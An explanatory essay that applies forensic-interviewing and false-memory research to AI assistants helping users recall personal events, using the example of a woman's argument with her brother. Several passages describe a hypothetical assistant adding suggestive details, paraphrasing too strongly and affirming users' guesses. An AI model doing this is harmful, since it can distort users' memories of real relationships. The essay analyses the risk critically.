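# How AI assistants should help people remember past events: what forensic interviewing research implies

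## How memory is rebuilt, and how questions enter it

Some people ask AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to help them remember past events. Psychologists have studied this kind of help for about fifty years, chiefly in forensic interviews, where a police officer or social worker questions a witness or a child about a possible crime. They have found that the wording of a question can change what a person reports, and sometimes what they later remember.

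Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants to remember an argument with her brother in the garden at their father's birthday party, and that it "got heated". The assistant replies that this sounds painful and asks whether that was when her brother started shouting at her in front of everyone. She answers, "Yes, I think so." She had not mentioned shouting or anyone watching. Her brother may well have shouted, but her "yes" could come from a memory, a guess, or a picture that formed as she read the question.

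### Remembering as reconstruction

The idea that people rebuild an event when they recall it comes mainly from the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett and his book *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett had people read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it out again later. In one version written twenty hours later, reprinted on DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page, a young man declines to join a war party "on the ground of family ties". In the original, he says that he might be killed and that his relatives do not know where he has gone. The reader remembered the refusal and the relatives, but turned them into the sort of excuse an English acquaintance might give.

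Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", in which people combine a few details that stand out with a schema, his term for the organised mass of their earlier experience. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that neither his experiments nor his theory shows that memory is always unreliable, although textbooks often read him that way and Bartlett sometimes made the claim himself. He picked an exotic story because he expected readers to change it. His theory implies that people reshape material that clashes with what they already know, while familiar material can survive largely intact. He even reported that one woman could still give two of the story's proper names about ten years after reading it. In *The Constructive Mind*, Wagoner interprets Bartlett's reconstruction as using the past to meet present needs, with distortion only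 one possible result.

So an assistant has no reason to presume that a user's memory is false. But the material used to rebuild a memory can distort it, and in a conversation some of that material comes from the other party. In *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, twenty people worked in pairs to recall "The War of the Ghosts" after fifteen minutes and again after a week. The story changed in much the same ways as it had for people working alone, but because the partners talked, the researchers could see some of the changes happen as they pictured scenes, deduced what must have happened, questioned each other and deferred to each other. With only ten pairs, the study is better evidence of how a partner's contributions enter a recollection than of how often they do.

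A question also acts as a retrieval cue, which is anything that helps bring a memory back. The obvious cue is not always a good one. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, showed people lists of 24 words, each beside a weakly related word, such as "train" beside BLACK. When people saw the same weak cues at the test, they recalled about 18 words. When the experimenters switched without warning to much stronger associates, such as "white" for BLACK, recall dropped to about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 recalled by a group with no cues at all. The strong cues did help people who had studied the list without any cue words, raising their recall from 11 words to more than 16.

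Psychologists explain these results by encoding specificity, the principle that a cue works to the extent that it matches how the person stored the information. Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled designing the experiments to prove Tulving wrong.

An assistant that knows only what the woman has typed about the garden party can offer only cues of the "white" sort, details that go with family arguments in general. Her own cues should work better. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*, a research review by Wheeler and Gabbert (2017), describes experiments in which people recalled around 90% of as many as 600 words when given three cues they had written for each word, but 17% when given three cues somebody else had written. However, they wrote their cues while studying the words, whereas the woman would be thinking of hers after the party, so the size of the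 gap tells us little about how much such cues would help with an old personal memory. The review also reports that when a cue failed, people tended to answer with whatever they most strongly associated with it. A generic prompt can therefore lead to a plausible wrong answer, which is worse than no answer.

### Where a detail came from

Once the woman has pictured her brother shouting, she has to work out, now or in a month, whether the picture came from the party or from the chat. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard framework for it. The central claim, as Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, is that people infer a memory's origin from its features, because the memory has no label stating where it came from. A scene with colours, places and sounds feels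 like something they saw, while traces of mental effort suggest something they imagined.

The inference is usually quick and good enough, but it goes wrong when memories from different sources have similar features. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it, because they assumed as they listened that it broke. People can also check a memory more slowly. Someone may vividly remember Frank talking at a party, then reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. But people tend to make that effort only when a mistake would have serious consequences. Mistakes are also more likely when time is short, attention is divided or the standard of proof is low, and all three may well be true of an evening chat with an assistant.

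Johnson and Mitchell add that false memories have, on average, less perceptual detail than true ones. This difference does not help much in judging a single memory, because people imagine some scenes vividly and remember some real ones faintly.

The woman may say "yes" without remembering anything, out of politeness or because shouting seems likely. If her brother never shouted, her answer is a false report, but she has a false memory only if she comes to recollect the shouting. She could also believe that he shouted without recollecting it, which falls between the two. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* distinguishes belief from recollection by noting that everyone believes they were born but nobody recollects it, and that some people vividly recollect events they no longer believe happened. If the woman knows that she guessed, she can take the guess back, but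 once she recollects the shouting, her answer no longer seems to her like a guess.

Experiments on question wording have to separate these outcomes, and their results depend heavily on how researchers define a memory. The systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* examined studies that misled adults, mostly students, about their own early lives. Under loose definitions, an average of 47% of participants responded to the suggestion. Under stricter definitions the figure fell to 15%, because many of the supposed memories were speculative, partial or only images. A chat log is even cruder evidence because it preserves only the person's "yes".

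### Three meanings of "confabulation"

Writers on memory and writers on AI both use the word "confabulation", for different things.

In neurology, confabulation is a symptom in which a patient, often one with damage to the frontal regions of the brain, describes events that never happened and sincerely believes they did. Johnson and Mitchell class it with delusions and hallucinations as a profound breakdown of source monitoring.

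In a looser sense, healthy people confabulate too, when they fill a gap in memory with something likely and don't notice or don't mention it. Pressure to answer and knowing what a reasonable answer would look like both encourage this. Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing*, a review of research and guidance, gives the example of children asked about a man's car, who are more likely to guess its colour than its model because they know plenty of colours. Similarly, an adult asked what her brother was wearing at a summer party can think of many sensible answers.

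The newest use of "confabulation" is for false details produced by language models, the programs that generate an AI assistant's replies. A language model builds a reply piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far, and it can produce a false detail as fluently as a true one. This is usually called "hallucination", but some writers prefer "confabulation" because the model has not misperceived anything. The result resembles human confabulation more closely than the cause does, since the model did not witness the event and has no memory of it with a gap to fill.

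Human gap-filling and a model's inventions can reinforce each other within a few messages. The model adds shouting, which is common in accounts of family rows. The woman agrees and, wanting to be helpful, adds that the guests went quiet. The next reply presents both details as fact in a neat paragraph, which she then reads as her own account. This can happen without anyone lying. Both details come from the same general knowledge of how arguments go, not from evidence about this one, but the apparent agreement may make the paragraph look well supported. This sequence follows from the mechanisms described above, but experiments would have to show how often it happens.

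### The ladder of questions

Forensic interviewers deal with the problem by sorting questions according to how much of the answer each one supplies. The ideal is free recall, in which people tell what they remember in their own words and order. Guides use different terms for the question types. The table follows the five types in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) and adds a sixth that is easy to mistake for an invitation. The examples all concern the garden party and assume that the woman has said only what she typed at the start.

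| Type | Example | What the question does |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened in the garden." | Opens a topic and leaves the content to her |
| Cued invitation | "You said it got heated. Tell me more about that." | Does the same, starting from a detail she has given |
| Directive question | "Whereabouts in the garden was this?" | Asks for one detail, which she has to produce herself |
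| Option-posing question | "Was it dark?" | Supplies the possible answers |
| Suggestive question | "He shouted at you, didn't he?" | Adds a detail and signals the answer |
| Faux invitation | "Tell me if it was dark." | Asks a narrower question in the wording of an invitation |

Researchers often group invitations, cued invitations and directive questions together as "recommended" questions. All three require the person to retrieve something from memory, whereas a person can answer an option-posing question by picking an option without remembering anything. Department of Justice Canada notes that experts disagree on whether directive questions are closer to open or closed questions, since the person must produce the answer but the interviewer chooses the topic.

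Henderson, Russo and Lyon (2019) coined the term "faux invitation" in *Forensic interviewers' difficulty with invitations*. They examined 434 interviews with children aged 4 to 12, nearly all about alleged sexual abuse, and found 7,723 prompts containing the words "tell me". About a quarter, 1,850, were faux invitations. Most of these were directive questions phrased as invitations, such as "Tell me where it happened", and only 53 were like "Tell me if it was dark". Children gave longer answers to true invitations, averaging about 12 words compared with 8 for faux ones, and were less often unsure or unresponsive. The wording may not fully explain the difference, because interviewers may have narrowed their questions when a child was already running out of things to say. The researchers also could not check whether the longer answers were accurate.

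The same interviews contained many open questions followed immediately by narrower ones, as in "Tell me what happened next. Did he hurt you?" Interviewers changed the type of question within a turn 1,074 times, and 80% of those changes were from an open invitation to something narrower. An assistant does the same if it asks an open question and then lists possible answers.

Szojka, Yashraj and Lyon trained a program to sort interview questions by type. In *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony*, they report that novice human coders find invitations and directive questions particularly hard to tell apart. Polite phrasing can also obscure a question's type. *Investigative interviewing of the child* (2016) points out that "Do you remember when it was?" is literally a yes/no question, and a child may answer it as one. Most adults will hear a request for the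 date. With adult users, the grammar of a question probably matters less than the details it contains.

The wording alone is not enough to judge those details. *Interviewer Question Types* (2016), a list of definitions for interviewers from the National Children's Advocacy Center, gives "It is okay to tell me that your father has been doing bad things ..." as an example of suggestion. The same words about the father after "You said that" are an example of acceptable reflection, if the child really did say so. The Department of Justice Canada states the general rule that any type of question can be leading if it contains information that the child has not provided.

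"Tell me more about the shouting" is therefore a sound cued invitation if the woman has written that her brother shouted. If she has written only that things got heated, the same prompt is suggestive, even though it looks open. A paraphrase can also be suggestive, for instance if the assistant restates "it got heated" as "he lost his temper".

After her "yes" in the opening exchange, the shouting counts as something she has confirmed, so every later question about it will look like proper follow-up. To classify such a question correctly, a reader has to check earlier in the conversation to see who mentioned the shouting first.

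### How an assistant differs from an interviewer

This ladder comes from a setting where the interviewer is in charge. A forensic interviewer's main purpose is to find out what happened. The interviewer first asks the child to say when they don't know something, not to guess, and to correct the interviewer's mistakes, and then raises the subject with an invitation.

With an assistant, the user starts the conversation, often with a theory. The woman might have opened by asking whether her brother's behaviour at the party counted as bullying. The first suggestion would then be hers, and the main concern is whether the assistant builds on it. She can also ask the assistant to guess what he probably said. No interviewer would do this, but it can be a reasonable request to make of an assistant, for example if she is writing a short story about the evening or trying to work out which year it was.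 A flat ban on supplying details, borrowed from forensic practice, would make it harder for the assistant to help with such requests.

The woman may also want something other than accuracy, such as comfort or a letter of apology to her brother. Wheeler and Gabbert list some everyday uses of remembering, including keeping a sense of who one is, learning from the past, solving a present problem, and growing closer to other people. A good letter of apology need not settle who was standing where, but it becomes a problem if she later reads it as a record of the evening.

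People's purpose in remembering can affect how well they remember. In *The serial reproduction of an urban myth*, students passed stories down a chain, each rewriting the last person's version, and recall was better when they imagined writing for a police officer than for a friend. The students were recalling stories they had just read, not events in their own lives. Still, people probably approach a chat with an assistant more like a conversation with a friend than a statement to the police.

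Usually, nobody has an independent record of what happened. Laboratory researchers have one because they staged or filmed the event, but forensic interviewers mostly do not. Sun and colleagues observe that without such a record, interviewers may never learn which of their questions produced false details, and so have less reason to change how they ask. In a criminal case, investigators can at least look for other evidence and lawyers can challenge the account, but the woman's conversation with the assistant involves neither. Her brother, a photograph or an old message might contradict her, but only if she brings them into the chat. If she thanks the assistant at the end, that is not evidence that he shouted.

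## Laboratory experiments on suggestion and false memory

In a typical laboratory experiment on suggestion, psychologists show people a film, ask some of them questions containing a false detail, and later test everyone's memory. If that group reports the detail more often than the others, the questions caused the difference. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

### Wording and presupposition

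In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Each student read a question that used one of five verbs for the crash: "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate ranged from 40.5 miles an hour for "smashed" to 31.8 for "contacted". The verb may not have changed the students' memories, since a student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 could have taken it as a hint.

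A second experiment therefore added a delay. Of 150 students who watched a film of a crash, a third answered the "smashed" question, a third the "hit" question and a third no question about speed. A week later, the researchers asked all of them whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the group not asked about speed. The students seem to have remembered a worse crash than they saw and added the broken glass that usually goes with one. They were not repeating a suggestion, because nobody had mentioned glass until then. An assistant that paraphrases the woman's "it got heated" too strongly could have a similar effect.

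Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, studied presuppositions, which are things that have to be true for a question to make sense. Asking how fast a car was going "when it passed the barn" presupposes a barn. Loftus showed 150 students a video with no barn in it. Half then read that question, and the other half read a version that didn't mention the barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

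To test whether the word "barn" had merely become familiar, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group then answered direct questions about things that were not in the film, such as whether they had seen a school bus. A second group answered questions that assumed those things were in the film, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. A third group answered neither kind of question. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions and said yes to 15.6%, 29.2% and 8.4% of them respectively. The difference between the first and third groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish whether merely mentioning something makes people more likely to falsely report seeing it.

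Both kinds of question can be answered yes or no, but the one that assumed there was a school bus distorted memory more. In the garden-party chat, "Was anyone else in the garden?" is therefore safer than "Did the other guests hear him shout?"

A suggestion can also change a memory in a way that is hard to recognise. Loftus had 40 students watch eight demonstrators disrupt a class. A question then referred to "the four demonstrators" for half the students and "the twelve demonstrators" for the rest. A week later, the first group remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average and the second 8.85. Only a tenth of each group gave the exact number they had read, and the difference remained when Loftus left those students out. Someone searching a chat log to see whether the user later repeated the assistant's words would miss this kind of shift.

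Questions that presuppose something true also influence what people report. After a film in which a car ran a stop sign, 53% of students whose first question mentioned the sign later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the others. So a leading question sometimes makes a report more accurate, but an assistant with no record of the event cannot determine when its questions have that effect.

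These students were describing films, but Loftus also reports interviews with 40 people about their own headaches. Those who were asked whether they got headaches "frequently, and, if so, how often" reported an average of 2.2 a week. The average was 0.7 among those asked the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently". A single adverb can therefore change what people report about their own lives. Nobody had counted the headaches, so it is unknown which group was more accurate, and the study did not test whether the wording had a lasting effect.

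Loftus concluded that people build the new information into their memory of the event. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, objected that misled people may never have noticed the original detail, or may trust the experimenter's version over their own. In their experiments, people might see a hammer, read about a screwdriver, and then choose between a hammer and a wrench. When the screwdriver was not an option, misled people picked the hammer almost as often as people who had not been misled. The false information had changed what people reported without erasing their memory of what they had seen, so the damage may be reversible.

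### Invented answers and approval

In these experiments the experimenter supplied the false detail, but an interviewer can also get a person to make one up. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, describe the standard method, which Ackil and Zaragoza introduced in 1998. People watch a film and then answer questions about it, including some about events that never happened. One group has to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answers only when certain. Later, everyone says which details they saw in the film and which only came up in the interview. People in the first group often claim to have seen things they had made up.

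Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, varied how the interviewer responded when people invented answers about a film. The interviewer told people that some of these answers were correct, and just repeated the others and added "O.K." A week later, people were more likely to remember seeing the invented details that the interviewer had confirmed, and were more confident about them. They were also more likely to volunteer those details one to two months later, when simply describing the film.

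Source monitoring may explain how this happens. To answer a question about something she did not see, a person has to picture it, which gives the invention some of the colour and detail of a real memory. She still knows she is guessing, but approval gives her a reason to stop doubting the answer and to think of it as something that happened. Riesthuis and colleagues report that after confirmatory feedback people doubted their inventions less, produced them more quickly when asked again and repeated them more consistently. An answer that comes quickly feels familiar. Over the following weeks, she may forget that she guessed but keep the picture and the confidence.

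An assistant that replies "That's a really significant detail" is giving milder feedback than the experimenters, who told people outright that they were right. The experiments therefore do not show how much ordinary warmth matters. But the assistant has no more basis for confirming the detail than the experimenters had.

The evidence for forced confabulation is less consistent than the classic studies suggest. Riesthuis and colleagues combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. The average effect was 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00), which means that a randomly chosen person who had to guess would report more invented details than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about two times in three. The effect fell to 0.32 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at studies that compared separate groups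 of people. It rose to 1.12 in studies that compared questions people had encountered before with new ones, but there the false premise of the earlier questions could have caused part of the effect, whether or not people were forced to answer. The researchers could not pool the results on feedback because only one of the relevant studies reported enough data.

People may form false memories even without pressure to answer. Pezdek and colleagues asked participants unanswerable questions, such as what logo was on a plain shirt. One group had to guess, while the other could reply "I don't know". People in the second group who answered anyway were more likely to give the same answer again later than those who had to guess. Riesthuis and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out everyone who said they didn't know. Those who remained may have believed their answers from the start. Still,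 they resemble users of an assistant who are free to say "I don't know" but offer a detail anyway.

People can also invent whole episodes. In work by Chrobak and Zaragoza, people saw a camp counsellor stand up to make an announcement, lose her balance and fall. An interviewer then told them, falsely, that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say what the prank was and who had played it. Weeks later, many remembered the prank. Chrobak and Zaragoza think that an invention is more likely to enter memory if it explains something the person witnessed. If they are right, "why" questions are particularly risky. The woman remembers that her brother was angry but may not know the reason. A motive that she and the assistant work out together would explain his anger, and so could enter her memory in the same way.

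### Repeating and imagining

In *Repeated Exposure to Suggestion and the Creation of False Memories* (1996), Zaragoza and Mitchell had people watch a film of a burglary and answer questions containing false details, some of which appeared once and others three times. People were more likely to say with confidence that they had seen the details that appeared three times than those that appeared once. This makes an assistant's summaries a hazard, because if each new reply restates the story so far, including the shouting, the woman meets the same suggestion repeatedly.

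Imagining an event can also make people think it more likely to have happened. In *Imagination Inflation* (1996), Garry, Manning and colleagues asked students how likely it was that various things had happened to them before the age of ten. Two weeks later, the students spent about a minute picturing some of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with a hand, and then rated the whole list again. Among students who had first rated the broken window as unlikely, 24% of those who imagined it gave it a higher rating the second time, compared with 12% of those who did not. Since some ratings rose without imagining, only the difference of 12 percentage points can be attributed to it.

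Nobody in that study knew whether participants had really broken a window in childhood. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination Inflation for Action Events*, used small actions they could track, such as breaking a toothpick. Participants performed some of the actions, later imagined some up to five times each, and in a final session said which ones they had performed. The more often they had imagined an action they had not performed, the more often they said they had performed it.

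According to the review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, imagining a childhood event usually raises people's belief that it happened only slightly, and afterwards they still tend to think it unlikely. Most of these studies were designed to measure belief, so they provide little evidence about recollection. The danger seems greater when a source the person trusts also suggests that the event happened, as in implantation studies.

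### Whole invented events

Loftus and Pickrell published the best-known implantation study, *The Formation of False Memories*, in 1995. Each of their 24 participants read four short stories about their own childhood, supposedly all from an older relative. Three were true. In the fourth, which the researchers had made up, the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five and was rescued by an elderly woman. The participants wrote down what they remembered of each event and then discussed them in two interviews. By the end, the researchers judged that six participants (25%) remembered the mall story fully or in part. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that such memories are possible, and said they could not estimate from it how common they are.

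The study became a standard reference in arguments over recovered memories of abuse, despite its small size. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated it in Ireland with 123 participants, after publishing their analysis plan. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have got lost in a shop. The false story named a place where the family had shopped, and often ended with the child being bought sweets as comfort.

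After reading the stories, 15% of participants reported what the researchers classed as a full or partial memory of being lost. This rose to 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second, a week or two later. Further discussion also increased memories of the true events, from 75% to 87%.

The interviewers mostly asked open questions. They asked what happened next or whether the person could remember anything else, and encouraged people to think a bit more because the memory might come back. Judged by wording alone, several of these prompts would be among the better types of question. But they all relied on a story that the person had just read and had reason to trust. Open questions can help a person elaborate a false event once it has been suggested to them.

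Participants rated the clarity of their false memories at 3.2 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for true events, and were less willing to testify about the false memories in court. When the researchers revealed that one story was false, 85% of participants correctly identified it.

In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) scored the transcripts of 423 participants by the same rules. Coders looked for signs of remembering, such as added details, mental images and explicit statements that the person remembered the event. They judged that 30.4% of the participants had a false memory and that another 23% had accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. The rate of false memories was 46.1% when the suggestion included facts about the person's own life and an exercise in imagining, but no photograph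 of the event. An assistant that knows a user's history and invites her to picture the scene would also be combining personal facts with imagining.

### The dispute over counting

When Murphy and colleagues asked participants directly, only 14% said they remembered being lost, compared with the 35% the researchers had counted as having a memory. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. The researchers' coders often disagreed about who had a memory, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

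Andrews and Brewin challenged this result in *Lost in the Mall?*, using the data and transcripts that Murphy's team had made public. They divided the false story into six core details, including being lost, crying and the older woman, and checked which of these each person explicitly remembered. On average, the people whom Murphy's team had credited with a false memory recalled fewer than two. Twenty percent of those with a supposedly "full" memory and 58 percent of those with a "partial" one did not recall being lost at all.

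About half of these participants also described a similar event that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin quote one participant who said that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence" but did not really remember the suggested occasion. After excluding such cases and applying stricter criteria, Andrews and Brewin counted five false memories, compared with the first team's 43.

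The same 123 people can therefore support very different headlines:

| What counts | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| They say they remember the event or believe it happened | 66% |
| Researchers judge that they remember at least part of it | 35% |
| They say they remember it | 14% |
| Researchers judge that they substantially remember all of it | 8% |
| They meet Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

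In a reply, *Still Lost in the Mall*, Wade and colleagues (2025) argue that the strict count excludes genuine false memories. They expect false memories to contain pieces of true experience, general knowledge and speculation, because people rebuild memories from whatever information they have. On this view, someone who had a real fright in one shop but remembers it happening in the shop from the story has a false memory, even though parts of it are true. They add that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice.

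Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, largely agree with Andrews and Brewin about the rates, but note that the reanalysis also has a reliability problem. Its coders' agreement score was only 0.49 for some details. A different team applying either set of rules might get different rates.

The critics have shown that the 35% overstates how many people came away with a vivid, complete memory of a fictional event, since very few did. But the strict figure is a poor guide to the risk in a conversation with an assistant, because it excludes people who end up with a distorted version of something real. Distortion is the more likely outcome for the woman, who did argue with her brother and could come to remember the argument as worse than it was.

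The 52% who believed without remembering also matter. Murphy and colleagues cite research on food in which believing in a childhood experience changed what people intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) recommend reporting beliefs and memories separately, citing an earlier study in which people rated their false memories, but not their false beliefs, as similar to real memories. It would be unfair to treat every such belief as a failure of memory, because the participants thought their own relative had told the story, and it is reasonable to believe a relative about something that happened when you were five.

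### From shopping centres to memories that matter

Implanting a memory takes a good deal of deception. Szojka and colleagues list what the lost-in-the-mall method relies on. Experimenters supply a complete story, attribute it to a trusted relative who was supposedly there, place it among true stories and ask about it repeatedly. Nothing is at stake, so participants have no reason to suspect a lie. Nearly everyone also knows what being lost would be like, so the gaps are easy to fill. In one experiment Szojka and colleagues describe, children were far more likely to accept a false story about being lost than one about a rectal enema, and most accepted neither.

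They conclude that these studies cannot meaningfully inform investigations of child sexual abuse and make false memories look more common than they are. Wade and colleagues, whose reply they discuss, argue that laboratory studies may underestimate the problem, because real cases can involve stronger influences. No experiment can settle this, because researchers cannot ethically try to make someone remember an assault by a parent. Murphy's team even told relatives to leave out events that might be upsetting, including true ones. The experiments therefore do not test the kinds of memories that lead people to break with their families or go to the police.

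People may give an assistant's suggestions less weight than these interviewers' because it was not at the event and cannot claim to be passing on a mother's account. But its suggestions could also have more influence, because it may be available every evening for months and the user may badly want an answer. Later experiments have put chatbots in the interviewer's role, but they too mostly use films and last about a week. The laboratory findings are a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size. False premises, repetition and approval all push reports towards the suggestion, and designers can guard against this without knowing exactly how often it happens with personally important memories.

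### Warnings and reversal

Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982), in *Inducing Resistance to Misleading Information*, found that warning people about misleading information helped when the warning came just before they read a misleading account. Those people also read more slowly, presumably because they were checking the account against what they remembered. A warning after the account did little.

Later research found more benefit from late warnings. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to Protect Eyewitness Memory Against the Misinformation Effect*, pooled 25 studies in which the warning followed the misinformation. On average, the warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its original size. This fits the hammer experiments, since a warning can only help people recover a detail they still have in memory.

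But a warning can also make people doubt things that are true. *Tainted Truth* (Echterhoff, Groll and Hirst, 2007) found that people who were warned about an account of an event became less willing to accept its accurate details. Something similar may have happened at the end of the Irish mall study, when participants learned that one of their four stories was false and 15% of them picked a true story as the false one. An assistant that followed every recollection with a warning about false memory could leave users less sure of what they had remembered correctly on their own. A narrower warning would carry less of this risk. If the assistant has introduced the shouting, it can say that this detail came from its own question and leave the rest of the woman's account alone.

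An assistant should give this warning promptly, because warnings may become less effective as memories age. Riesthuis and colleagues report that in the prank experiments, people who were warned before the memory test a week later showed no clear effect of the details they had been forced to invent. After eight weeks, a warning no longer prevented the effect, and the false prank appeared even in the accounts of people who had rejected it at one week. By then they had presumably forgotten where the story came from.

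*Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Can Be Reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to reverse false memories of whole events. With the help of parents, the researchers suggested two plausible but false childhood events to each of 52 participants, alongside two true ones. After three interviews, the rate of false memories was 27% with mild suggestion and 56% with heavy suggestion. A new interviewer then explained that memories can come from family stories or photographs, and that repeated attempts to remember can create false ones. The interviewer also asked participants to consider where their own memories had come from. The rates dropped to about 15% and 25%, roughly where they had been at the first interview, while memories of the true events changed much less. A year later, after participants had learned the truth, the rate was 5%.

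The new interviewer did not have to say which events were false, so the method is promising for an assistant, which would not have that information. The assistant could ask the woman whether her memory of her brother shouting comes from the evening itself, from what relatives said afterwards, or from her chat with it. However, the participants were students with recent false memories of harmless events and no reason to cling to them. Someone who has already confronted her brother about the shouting may find the question much harder to consider.

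## Trials of the cognitive interview with adult witnesses

An interviewer can avoid suggestion and still learn little from a witness. In the 1980s, the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher designed the cognitive interview in the United States to help cooperative witnesses remember more without leading them. Researchers have since tested it in more than a hundred laboratory experiments, so it is an obvious model for an assistant that helps adults remember. But nearly all of these experiments tested memory for events that certainly happened, usually minutes or days earlier, whereas users may ask an assistant about something that happened decades ago or may not have happened at all.

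### An alternative to hypnosis

American police sometimes used hypnosis to help witnesses remember, but several states had restricted its use as evidence because it may distort memory. Fisher and Geiselman (1988), in *Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview*, wanted a method that avoided these problems. They started from encoding specificity, which the experiment with "train" and BLACK illustrates, and from the principle that a memory can be reached by several routes, so one cue may reach a detail that another has missed. A witness who says "I don't know" when asked whether a robber wore jewellery may mention a necklace when asked to describe the robber's shirt.

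They also listened to recordings of 11 interviews by eight experienced robbery detectives in Miami. A typical interview contained three open questions and 26 short-answer ones. The detectives usually interrupted the answer to an open question after about 7.5 seconds, and no witness got to finish a first account. When one woman began to describe the suspect's height, the detective stopped her to ask for his age first. Most of the detectives who asked their questions in a set order could not say why. A few said the order matched the report they had to fill in afterwards.

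### The steps of the interview

The interviewer begins by building rapport, because remembering takes concentration and anxious witnesses find it harder to concentrate. Fisher, Hopper and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the Cognitive Interview for Victims of Sexual Assault*, advise against building rapport through small talk, which can seem forced. They prefer to explain how the interview will go and ask whether the person still wants to take part.

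The interviewer then hands control to the witness, with words such as "you know what happened, and I don't". Witnesses who expect short questions give short answers and wait for the next question, so the interviewer does most of the mental work. Users may need the same explanation from an assistant, since they are used to asking it questions and getting answers.

The next technique is context reinstatement, in which the interviewer asks the witness to think back to the place and to what she was feeling and thinking, often with her eyes closed to shut out distractions. It is based on the principle of encoding specificity. The interviewer suggests what kinds of thing to think about and leaves the witness to supply the content. In the garden-party chat, "Think back to where you were in the garden" would fit the method, but "Picture the crowded garden" would fit only if the woman had said it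 was crowded.

The interviewer also asks her to report everything, including fragments and details that seem trivial. Witnesses cannot always tell what matters to an investigation, and recalling one fragment may bring back another. But the instruction may lead her to report memories she is less sure of, so interviewers usually tell her not to guess.

The witness then gives her account in her own way while the interviewer listens. In one of Fisher and Geiselman's studies, about 35% of the correct statements in an interview came from this first account. Interruptions break her concentration, and after a few she learns to keep her answers short.

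The interviewer bases the order of the follow-up questions on what the witness is picturing. Fisher and Geiselman assume that she has several mental pictures of the event and recalls details from whichever one she has in mind. While she is picturing the robber's face, a question about his glasses is easy to answer, but a question about his voice makes her drop that picture and search for something else. They cite an experiment in which switching between sights and sounds reduced recall by up to 19%. An assistant that asked about who, where and when in a fixed order would repeat the detectives' mistake.

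To help the witness recall more, the interviewer can ask them to recount the events in a different order, such as backwards, or from a different perspective, such as that of someone else who was there. Both techniques are based on the principle that a memory can be retrieved in several ways. Recounting events backwards also makes it harder to rely on what usually happens next.

Finally, the interviewer tells the witness that she may think of more details or corrections later, and asks her to get in touch if she does. People often recall new things on a second attempt, an effect psychologists call reminiscence.

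### More details and more errors

In a typical trial, people watch a film of a crime and then have either a cognitive interview or a comparison interview. Researchers check the witnesses' accounts against the film. In the first three experiments, which used police training films, the cognitive interview produced roughly 25–35% more information than a standard police interview.

Köhnken, Milne and colleagues (1999), in *The cognitive interview*, pooled 55 comparisons from 42 studies, with nearly 2,500 interviewees. The cognitive interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a person given the cognitive interview would report more correct details than a person in the comparison group nearly three times in four. Incorrect details also increased, by 0.28 standard deviations. The accuracy rate (the share of reported details that are correct) was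 85% for the cognitive interview and 82% for the comparison groups.

Eleven years later, Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, again found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. People were no more likely to report things that were not part of the event at all. Older adults seemed to benefit even more than younger ones.

It may seem odd that errors can rise while accuracy holds steady. Suppose a standard interview produces 50 details and a cognitive interview produces 80, with the accuracy rates that Köhnken and colleagues found:

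| Interview | Correct details | Wrong details | Accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| Cognitive | 68 | 12 | 85% |

The cognitive interview adds three errors, an increase of a third, but it also adds 27 correct details, so a larger share of the whole account is right. A detective would usually welcome this, because each detail is a lead to check and a wrong one wastes only some effort. The woman remembering the garden party may have no way to check, and one of the extra errors could be the thing she accuses her brother of. She probably needs a few reliable details more than a long account.

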